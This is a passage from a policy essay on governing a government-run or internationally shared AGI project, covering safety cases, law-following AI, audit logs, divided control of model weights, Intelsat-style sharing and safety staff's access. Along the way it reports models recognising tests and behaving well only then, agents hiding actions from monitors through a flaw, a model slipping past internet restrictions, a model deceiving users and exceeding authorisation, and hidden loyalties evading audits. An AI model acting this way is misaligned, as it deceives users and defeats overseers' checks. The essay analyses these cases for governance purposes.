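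A pause in the project's first year would come too early for such mechanisms. RAND's researchers think they may take several years to develop and deploy, and a proposal for a more flexible kind estimates that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted effort. Energy records, satellite images and visits could help sooner, mainly by finding large data centres that a country hasn't declared. Hastings-Woodhouse takes encouragement from a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists worked together to test ways of checking compliance with a treaty limiting nuclear tests, but that treaty dated from 1974, 14 years earlier. Verification work should therefore start well before the AGI project does, and a government that never starts such a project could still use the results.

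### Whether anyone can write the safety case

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. She still wants the project to stop at any checkpoint where its staff can't produce one. She concludes that pauses will probably be necessary and that following her rules would delay AGI until the science improves.

In early sketches of safety cases, Anthropic said a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. It aimed instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Such an argument is difficult to base on test results, because a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends. A good result therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe.

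Researchers can divide a safety argument into smaller claims. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, is examining four claims about OpenAI's models: that training gave them no incentive to work secretly against their developers, that hard tests cannot provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If all four hold, the argument is fairly strong. But a hidden weakness in the monitoring could undermine the last two at once, because an undetected attempt would look the same as no attempt. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found such a weakness at OpenAI, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI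 says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Under the strict rule, a government might start a project to win a race and soon have to halt it for an unknown length of time. Its leaders would be tempted to keep the rule but lower the standard, accepting as a safety case whatever document the technical team could finish by the deadline. Hastings-Woodhouse relies on the board to refuse. The board could make refusing easier by publishing, before the first training run, what kinds of evidence it would accept and reject.

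OpenAI faced the same scientific problem in September 2026 and set itself a weaker rule. It had paused training of its most capable models after one of them got through a gap in its internet restrictions. On 29 September, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It said the documentation for a training run would ideally amount to a safety case, but called such cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Training resumed on 1 October. Hastings-Woodhouse would have kept training paused until the team had a safety case that convinced the board.

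The guidelines still contain much that a government project could copy. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise its thoughts. Staff should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that the guidelines also ask people to put their objections in writing before a run. He would count the full list as a large improvement, but not as a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

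By November, OpenAI had gone further by introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with those of the proposed government project.

| | Hastings-Woodhouse's design | OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a training run | An expert board, by supermajority | The research lead, head of safety and chief scientist |
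| Where the approval power comes from | An act of Congress | Company policy |
| What happens without a good safety case | The project stops at the checkpoint | Safety cases were still a goal when training resumed in October |
| Who looks in from outside | Inspectors general and Congress's auditors | Four research organisations, under agreements with OpenAI |

OpenAI's board plays a smaller part than the government board would. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Altman promised in September that the outside researchers would see as much as employees do, but thezvi points out that they have less access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

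OpenAI has nevertheless made real sacrifices. In the same week as the September guidelines, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and had exceeded what they authorised. thezvi reports that Altman described this as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. A government board would therefore face a harder decision, since a President who thinks he is about to lose a race may still want a model that deceives its users.

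OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared limits would also require every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this and what governments would do. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is one possible answer, since Congress could give the board authority over several private companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over power plants with different owners.

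## Limits on what the government itself may do with the project

The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design judges only technical safety. Suppose a model passes every checkpoint, hides nothing from its overseers and does exactly what its operators ask. If the President then tells it to find embarrassing material on a senator who opposes him, the board has no reason to object, because the model is working properly.

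Today, a President who wants that done needs people willing to do it, and AI could remove that need, just as it could in a coup. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes two other checks that AI would weaken. Officials leak, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, and human bureaucracies are often slow enough for a judge to step in. By default, AI systems would not leak and might finish the work before anyone reached a court.

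Human employees provide inconsistent protection, though. In 2025, a court barred Elon Musk's DOGE team from Social Security records, but many employees kept giving it access because they feared losing their jobs, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* Safeguards on government AI could be imperfect and still protect as well as human employees do.

### Refusals, audits and published rules

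The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. An agent in government would serve its superiors loyally but refuse to break a core set of laws, including central parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its boss.

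One of their scenarios shows the abuse they want to block. In 2032, a President who is behind in several swing states secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to kill her rival. The agents take over the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

Punishing someone after a government AI agent breaks the law is a poor substitute for preventing the violation. Officials often have legal immunity, governments pay damages on their behalf, and a President can issue pardons. Prison also does not deter an AI agent. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that few of the forty or so scholars present disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters officials. *Law-Following AI* therefore proposes that agencies test agents before using them in sensitive work and bar any that fail. Congress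 could also void official actions taken by agents that had not passed the test.

A model could pass such a test and still make an exception for one person, which audits for hidden loyalties are meant to catch. Researchers can check whether these audits work by having one team train a model with a concealed objective and giving another team varying levels of access to try to find it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that models with a narrow loyalty to a particular principal can get past auditors who only test their behaviour from outside. Auditors therefore probably need the weights, the training data and a record of who changed what. They also need to work for someone other than the person the model might secretly serve, which in a government project rules out most of the executive branch.

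Published rules for model behaviour make it harder to secretly change what a model will do and for whom. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such rules for their models. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments forbid their AI from serving partisan interests and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. If the rules are public, outsiders can see when one is removed, and auditors know what to test for. But a classified list of exceptions would make the published rules useless, so Congress would have to forbid exceptions or insist on seeing them all.

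The rules could also restrict the project as an organisation. Forethought suggests limiting its right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits address a slower abuse, in which the project uses its wealth to influence the people who oversee it.

### Logs and access for outsiders

Logs address the risk that officials will misuse a model that is itself sound. For each high-stakes use, such as a search through Americans' private data, the project would record who gave the order, what legal authority they cited and what the model did. Inspectors would need their own copy of these logs. An AI agent's memory may be erasable, as *Law-Following AI* points out, and the official whom inspectors are investigating may be the one who wants to erase it.

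A log does little to constrain a President who can simply stop keeping it, and recent events show how a record-keeping law can fail. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires Presidents to preserve their official records. In April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, declared that the act is unconstitutional and that the President need not comply with it. The following month, a federal judge ordered White House aides to keep complying. Point of Order's *OLC’s Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026) contrasts Congress's muted reaction with its response in 2002, when a comparatively minor change by President Bush led to several hearings and a bipartisan bill.

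Access for Congress, the courts and opposition parties would make abuses harder to conceal. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether developers could design government AI to report automatically to congressional committees, comply with subpoenas and court orders, or let other AI systems audit it without revealing secrets. Nobody has a finished design yet. Access also has legal limits. The law firm Sidley (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that executive privilege may cover some of the President's conversations with private advisers. If a contractor's chief executive advised the President informally about the project, Congress might have to go to court to learn what the advice was.

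Giving the opposition access to the models themselves prevents a different abuse, in which one party keeps the best AI for itself. If the administration uses the project to plan legislation and test its arguments, the opposition should be able to use a model of the same quality. But the opposition's queries would reveal its strategy, so the inspectors who read them shouldn't answer to the President.

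### Dividing control

Anyone who holds the weights and enough chips can retrain a model to stop refusing requests. Splitting control of both among several bodies is meant to stop a small group from doing that in secret. For instance, five bodies might each hold part of the key to the weights, so that any three could unlock them together, while a separate agency allocates computing power.

Suppose the key is divided among five bodies, and each independently has a 20% chance of going along with an improper request. The chance that at least three agree is about 6%. But if the President can dismiss three of them and appoint loyal replacements, it is close to 100%. After June's Supreme Court ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, dividing the key among executive agencies may therefore achieve very little. Giving part of it to Congress's own staff is also a problem, because the Court ruled in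 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Judges are a more natural choice for requests that resemble search warrants.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends using several contractors for military AI. This limits the damage from a hidden loyalty, because whoever planted it would have to corrupt several companies' systems. Having several contractors protects less well against an order from the top, because an official can take a request that one company's model refuses to another company's model. All the contractors would therefore need to meet the same standard for refusing.

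Time limits on emergency authority stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect fast-moving AI threats to make Presidents rely more on emergency powers. The project could build time limits into its software so that, for example, a model's permission to search private data expires after 30 days unless Congress renews it. The permission would then end without anyone having to take it away from a President who wanted to keep it.

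### An order to watch the opposition

Suppose Congress has enacted all these safeguards. The President says that a foreign power is funding his opponents, and orders the project to analyse the messages, travel and finances of forty opposition politicians. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes a classified opinion calling this lawful counter-intelligence.

The opinion has force because the President's interpretation of the law binds the executive branch and OLC usually supplies it on his behalf, according to Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, which adds that courts don't review most executive action. The opinion also protects the people who carry out the order. Attorney General Eric Holder thought a Bush administration practice for interrogating detainees was unlawful but wouldn't prosecute anyone who had followed OLC's guidance in good faith,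 according to Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield*. Engineers who hesitate to carry out the order will hear that it is legal and that they won't be prosecuted for obeying it.

Something similar has happened without AI. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush had the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required, relying on secret legal opinions. The public found out in 2005 because officials talked to *The New York Times*, which an AI system would not have done.

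The table follows the order past each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who would notice the order? | Could it stop the order? | How it depends on the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Whoever reads the record of the refusal | Yes, at once | Fails if the model must accept OLC's opinion, or if officials can retrain it |
| Audit for hidden loyalties | Nobody, since the model is obeying an official order | No | Officials may choose the auditors |
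| Published rules | Anyone who can compare them with the logs | No | Officials must keep to them |
| Logs open to an inspector general | The inspector | No | The President can dismiss the inspector |
| Automatic reports to Congress, including opposition members | Members of both parties | Slowly, by cutting off money | Little, if officials can't switch the reports off |
| A judge's approval before the model may search private data | The judge | Yes, at once | Officials may mislead the judge |
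| Divided control of weights and compute | The other keyholders, but only if the order needs retraining or more chips | Only in that case | The President may replace keyholders |
| Time limit on emergency authority | Congress, when renewal is due | Only after the limit expires | The President may claim a power that needs no emergency |
| Several contractors | A contractor who objects | No, because another can do the work | Officials choose the contractor |

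Whether the model refuses depends partly on how much information it has. An operator is unlikely to state his real purpose. He may ask for the foreign contacts of forty phone numbers, and later for their owners' travel records. Each task looks like routine intelligence work, so the model can't recognise the abuse unless it has access to the owners' identities and the earlier request.

Suppose the model's instructions do include the classified opinion. If its designers told it to accept the executive's official interpretation of the law, it goes ahead, and the safeguard has failed in the case it was meant for. *Law-Following AI* considers having the model predict what a court would decide instead. The model would probably then refuse here, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so it would sometimes have no basis for a prediction. It could also rely entirely on its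 own reading of the law, but it might then reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares.

The inspector general would see the search in the logs and could report it, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week back in office in 2025. Automatic reports to Congress are a better warning because nobody on the President's staff decides whether to send them. An opposition member who reads one normally can't discuss it in public. But the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so a senator who was alarmed enough could describe the surveillance on the Senate floor.

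The forty politicians can't easily sue, because they don't know anyone is watching them. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. A time limit would also come too late, since a model might analyse forty people's records in an afternoon.

Two remaining safeguards could stop the order before it does harm: a model that doesn't automatically defer to the Office of Legal Counsel, and a judge whose approval unlocks the data. If either works, the President can still tell human analysts to do the job. But he would need many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or leak, which is roughly the protection Americans have now.

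### Whether a model should refuse its government

Military law requires American service members to refuse unlawful orders. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the military should be the final check on a President who orders a coup or the killing of a rival. An AI system that takes over a soldier's work should arguably have the same duty to refuse unlawful orders.

If a model can refuse government orders when it decides they go too far, it is harder to correct when it is mistaken. A misaligned model could also use the law as an excuse to disobey, and an enemy might exploit a model's willingness to refuse. Suppose malware is spreading through the power grid and causing blackouts, and officials order a model to disable it on thousands of privately owned computers. If the model refuses because it considers this illegal hacking, or because the attackers have planted a forged court order, the blackouts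 spread while officials try to change its decision.

Refusals also give power to whoever trains the model. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, and critics blamed the politics of the company's staff. Such influence would matter much more in a military system. An elected President could fairly ask why a few engineers should decide which of his lawful orders the army's computers carry out. In a government project, the engineers might work for the President, in which case the refusals would reflect his values instead.

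*Law-Following AI* proposes, as a compromise, tying a model's refusals to the law rather than to the developer's values. Elected legislatures made the law, people largely agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about what it means. A President's supporters and critics could both accept a model that won't commit murder for either side.

Requiring models to follow the law reduces the developers' discretion but doesn't remove it. Participants at the Cambridge workshop asked whether a model should follow the literal text of a law or its purpose, and how strictly it should comply, given that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Someone has to decide these questions before training begins. A single judge's ruling could also change the behavior of every government model overnight. *Law-Following AI* suggests that three district judges, drawn at random from around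 the country, might hear such disputes first.

The law can also permit terrible things. Ghiotto notes that the military's duty to disobey applies only to unlawful orders. A party that controlled Congress could legalise surveillance of its opponents, and *Law-Following AI* concedes that a law-following model in a dictatorship might become a tool of repression. The compromise therefore offers much less protection against a President who can rewrite the law than against one who breaks it.

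Developers also may not be able to make legal compliance work in practice, a question Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. *Law-Following AI* itself acknowledges that current alignment methods often fail in frontier models. A model might refuse illegal orders in every test and obey them later, so a government that relied on refusals alone would be taking a large risk.

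Much of the conflict over control disappears if a model may refuse but not resist. It would decline the task, record why and send the dispute to the judges, who would need clearance to read OLC's opinion. It would not sabotage anything, deceive its operators or try to prevent anyone from shutting it down. The President could switch off a model that had gone wrong, but only several bodies acting together could retrain it to drop a refusal. In the blackout example, human staff could act while the judges deliberated. This would be slower, and in a real emergency the delay might harm some people. But a model that carries out any order with a legal memo attached seems worse for all but the most urgent tasks.

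A President might reply that Congress can't impose this on him, because he has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* leaves that constitutional question open. Congress could avoid part of it by refusing to pay for models that haven't passed the tests, although O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter say the limits of that power still need research.

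## Sharing a government project with allied states or investors

Almost every check described so far is American, and a determined President could weaken many of them by replacing people. He can't replace the leaders of allied countries such as Japan, so several proposals would give foreign governments or shareholders a part in running the project.

### If the first AGI project ends up governing the world

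Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the most ambitious reason for sharing. Whoever builds AGI first has to decide what rules it follows and whom it obeys, and the obvious arrangement gives the project's board final authority. If AGI then improves itself so quickly that superintelligence soon follows, the board might be able to disarm every army, stop rival projects and automate nearly the whole economy. That would make it a world government, even if nobody intended to create one. Nobody knows how fast AI would improve, or for how long, so Forethought treats this only as a possibility to take seriously.

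A company would be a poor choice to run an AGI project, because corporate boards aren't designed to hold political power and an AGI loyal to a chief executive could make him a dictator. Several governments would be safer than one, since the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. Forethought would limit the group to democracies, mainly because the United States would never accept a vote of the whole world, and would fix each country's votes in advance so that nobody could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

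One of its arguments for stopping at democracies is odd because it measures moral diversity by counting people rather than opinions. On this measure, going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases diversity by eight orders of magnitude, while going on to all eight billion adds only about one more. But a hundred million voters in rich allied countries may agree on a good deal that most Nigerians or Indonesians would dispute.

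Sharing the project would also replace outside checks with inside ones, which is an improvement only if the partners can stop each other. A coalition would be harder to restrain from outside than a single state, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer rivals. By contrast, Forethought thinks a company is the least likely of the candidates to become a world government, because its own government can take control of it. The reply is that a government would take over a successful company anyway, in haste and without its allies.

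### The Intelsat plan

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Members invested in it and received satellite service and a share of the returns, while private contractors built the satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model and calls the result "Intelsat for AGI".

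The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes most advanced chips, but it wouldn't be a founder because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later.

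The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ computing operations outside the project unless it approved them and could check that the new model wouldn't learn to automate AI research. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get free shares, access to some of the models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that stayed out and didn't respect the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

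Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding country's leaders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. All these rules would be temporary, and the members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

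Forethought has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the plan, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. It published the details anyway so that politicians would have a worked-out version if they suddenly wanted one.

### What 52% of the votes can do

The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States would win every ordinary decision even if everyone else voted against it.

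Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States alone would be 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds. With the other eight founders, it would have 67%, which is barely enough. If those eight held equal amounts and one refused, the total would fall to 65.1%, and it would need another 1.5 points from other shareholders.

That assumes every share carries a vote. Companies and individuals may buy some of the 23%, but their shares have no votes, and the plan doesn't say whether those shares still count towards the total. If they don't, the American position is much stronger.

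| Who buys the 23 points for sale | Votes in total | US share of the votes | Points the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments only | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Half governments, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies and individuals only | 77 | 67.5% | None |

In the last case, the only remaining check on the United States is that it needs the support of five of the other eight founders. The same would be true on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. The original Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring the American votes plus a fixed number of points from other members, and a treaty on AGI could easily copy that rule.

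The allies' influence also depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list includes choosing the contractor, limiting whom the model may be loyal to, deploying a model, releasing weights, and enforcing or amending the treaty. The members would also need a two-thirds majority to adopt a policy on when models are safe enough to develop further. Washington would decide anything else, such as an ordinary budget.

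The other members can never have more than 48% of the votes if every share counts, so they can block a major decision but can't force one on the United States. The wording of each question therefore matters, because the allies can stop a training run if continuing past a checkpoint needs a two-thirds vote, but the United States can keep it going alone if pausing needs two-thirds. Washington could also use its votes to block any penalty for breaking the treaty. Someone who could change only one clause of the draft might choose to make stopping the default at every checkpoint.

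Most of the world would have almost no influence. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but its free shares would be about 0.9%, too few for a board seat, which requires more than 1%. Forethought admits this is unjust but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a real say.

### Two rival designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, which would require much less of Washington. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that contributed more money received more technology and earlier access. The US government would make the decisions and would notify or consult the allies, who could object or leave but would have no votes. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would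 guard them.

The partnership would start with one cluster and one model. If that worked, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them to nobody else until the next generation arrived. Private laboratories would then have to join or settle for smaller models, even without a law banning them from competing.

The proposal ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one. It comes first on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, but second on security and last on feasibility. These are the judgements of one researcher, who seems to expect a lot from consultation. For example, the researcher argues that a rival state would fear a surprise attack less because an American leader would find it hard to bring allies and companies into such a plan secretly. But if the President only had to notify allies,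 he could do so an hour before the attack. An ally that left in protest would lose its money and its access, and it would gain less by leaving as the project got closer to success.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors all over the world, including governments that Washington regards as rivals. The host government would set the safety rules and could block a training run or a release, so this would still count as state control even if the state owned no shares. In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the companies or tax away their profits.

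Bostrom claims that ownership by investors worldwide would be more equal than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96. He puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. That is a small improvement, and it measures money more than control. In his illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If 1,000 of a company's million shares were the 1,000-vote kind, they would outvote all the rest combined. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but he suggests that the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders.

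The main moral objection comes from Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk. In an exchange with Bostrom summarised in *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), Dai objects that the plan would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that the present system doesn't tax people for increasing that risk, and that it might be wrong to punish them afterwards for following its incentives. He says higher taxes on the winners would still be compatible with his model. He also accepts that anyone who wants to pause AI needs a different proposal.

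The table compares the three designs. The times to set them up are rough guesses, based partly on Algon.

| | Intelsat for AGI | US-led allied partnership | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Nine governments and several countries' data centres to protect | One host country guards everything | Company security, plus whatever the host government requires |
| Time to set up | Years, because it needs a treaty | Probably years, starting with a pilot | Months, because the companies exist |
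| Legitimacy | Governments vote, mostly rich democracies | Allied governments are consulted | Anyone with money can take part |
| Check on concentrated power | Allies can block major decisions | Allies can complain or leave | Company and government restrain each other |
| What the United States gives up | Sole control of major decisions, and half the data centres | Some secrecy, and some of the benefits | The option of nationalizing, and some profits |

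The allied partnership is the easiest of the three for a President to accept, but it restrains him least. Open Global Investment is the closest to what already exists and would protect the company from a President's control as long as he respected its property rights. Intelsat for AGI gives foreign governments the most power, if Washington can be persuaded to join.

### Whether Washington would join

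The obvious benefit of sharing a project is that partners would help pay for it. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so the eight allies would pay $150 billion of that and the United States $520 billion. Foreign researchers might also be more willing to help if their own countries had a say.

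The allies could also make threats. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea have other essential suppliers. These countries could withhold supplies, forbid their citizens to work on an American project, or start a project of their own. An allied project without the United States might combine their chips with British and Canadian researchers and French electricity. But Japan and South Korea rely on American troops to deter China, and they probably wouldn't risk losing that protection. The allies could probably slow an American project, but they would struggle to replace it.

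How well either argument works depends on what American leaders expect. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they will like the savings but see little need for a treaty. If they expect superintelligence within a few years, $150 billion will seem trivial, but the allies' threats will be more believable because they will be frightened too. Forethought thinks the project is more likely to happen in the second case, although it considers the first case more likely overall. A President in the second case would also have the most to lose by sharing control. He might agree if he feared losing his chip supply and wasn't yet sure he could win alone, but he may not be in that position for long.

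Some of the terms would be hard for any President to accept. Forethought doubts that the United States would agree to kill switches that let foreign leaders shut down its data centres. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

### Leaks and seizure

The Manhattan Project supports two objections to sharing: allies can leak secrets, and the host can keep everything for itself. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1946, Congress cut Britain off from the technology, although President Roosevelt had agreed in writing that full cooperation should continue after the war.

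The risk from leaks depends on what the partners share. Suppose a spy agency has a 20% chance of breaking into each of nine founders' systems, independently of the others. If every founder knows how to train the model, the agency has about an 87% chance of stealing that knowledge from at least one of them. If each founder instead holds one part of a key to the weights, and a thief needs six parts, the agency has about a 0.3% chance of getting enough. Sharing control of the weights this way could be fairly safe, but sharing the research with every member would be reckless. A treaty could give the allies votes, keys and inspectors without the training methods, though they would then depend on American experts to explain what they were voting on.

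Seizure is harder to prevent. A divided key protects stored weights, but the weights normally have to be unlocked to run a model, so soldiers who occupied a working data centre might be able to take them. The United States would have half the chips and, if the contractors were American, most of the engineers, so it could probably train a replacement even if the allies switched everything off in time. The safeguards might delay it by several months, which could matter a great deal in a crisis, but they wouldn't make seizure impossible.

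Data centres abroad and foreign keyholders protect the allies against Washington, but they make leaks more likely by giving spies more places to attack. The allied partnership keeps everything on American soil under American guard, which makes theft harder but seizure by Washington almost effortless.

Bostrom would rather rely on property law than on a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair payment covers even foreign shareholders. Payment may be worth little, though, because a government could seize an AGI company, pay every shareholder in full and still have the AGI. One of Bostrom's examples of a broken treaty illustrates this. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and seized them after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million in compensation,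 but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

### What early Intelsat shows

One encouraging fact about Intelsat's early history is that the United States could have built the satellites alone but chose to share them without much pressure from its allies, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the interim rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 points from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so Europe could delay such a decision but couldn't block it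 forever.

In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The organization launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. Permanent rules took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system. The United States, the dominant member, had accepted limits on its power and had expected to lose its majority.

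But Washington wanted the satellites partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have defeated the purpose. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. The United States could benefit from its own AGI without anyone else's permission. The military also had its own satellite systems, so joining Intelsat didn't require the Pentagon to share its most important military technology. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, mainly because of chips. That gives allies some leverage while the project is being built, but much less once it has succeeded.

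The kind of renegotiation that went well for Intelsat could therefore go badly for AGI. It might happen up to five years after AGI arrives, when Washington may need its allies least, and any amendment would need American votes. The draft treaty doesn't specify what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement. If the interim rules simply continued, the United States could keep its 52% by refusing to settle. The founders could instead agree at the start that the American majority expires on the deadline, which would give Washington a reason to negotiate.

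## Keeping safety teams working through a change of control

The safety board, the inspectors and the allied keyholders would depend on a small number of technical people to find out what a model can do and explain it to them. Most of these people work for AI companies or for small nonprofits that test the companies' models. A takeover could cut many of them off from the models in a day, as the US government showed in June 2026.

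### Who would lose access

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). While the order was in force, a safety researcher on a work visa could not legally test the company's most capable models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, but only for those two models.

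Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, according to figures that Just Security cites. Some of them are citizens, so fewer than 70% would lose access, but the laboratories don't publish their own numbers.

The June order was an export control, and the government can license individual exceptions to export controls. A government project would probably classify its work, which is a higher barrier. Non-citizens can't get security clearances, although a few can get limited access by other means. For citizens, the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) estimates a wait of several months for a Secret clearance, and six months to more than a year for Top Secret with access to the most restricted intelligence. A safety team of 40 might include 15 non-citizens. If the other 25 wait nine months for clearances while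 the project finishes a new model every four months, the project will have finished two models before anyone on the team may look at either.

Export rules can also affect safety staff more than their colleagues. Researchers test whether a model could help someone build a weapon by trying to get weapons information out of it, and releasing that information to a foreigner can count as an export. According to Just Security, laboratories may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some of these tests while letting them use the models for other work. An engineer excluded from the tests could still work on making the model more capable.

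People who do get clearances still won't see everything, because classified programmes divide information into compartments and admit only those who need to know it. A team that finds a model hiding its reasoning might be unable to tell the team monitoring that model in use, because the second team is in another compartment. Neither team could publish, so a researcher might leave after three years with no work she could show a university.

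She might also have to choose between pay and authority. As a federal employee she could have the power to make decisions, but her pay would be capped, and criminal law forbids employees to take part in matters that directly affect their own finances. If she still owned shares in Anthropic, she would need a waiver to help decide whether to halt a model Anthropic was building. As a contractor she could keep her salary and shares, but she could only advise, because the law reserves discretionary government decisions for officials.

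Outside evaluators would need clearances too, or the project might replace them. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who has just joined OpenAI, warned in June that testing was moving from civilian standards bodies to the intelligence agencies and would become "primarily classified", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). His employer has an interest in the matter, but METR and Redwood Research found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring because OpenAI gave them access, and an intelligence agency would have less reason to do so.

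### What to arrange beforehand

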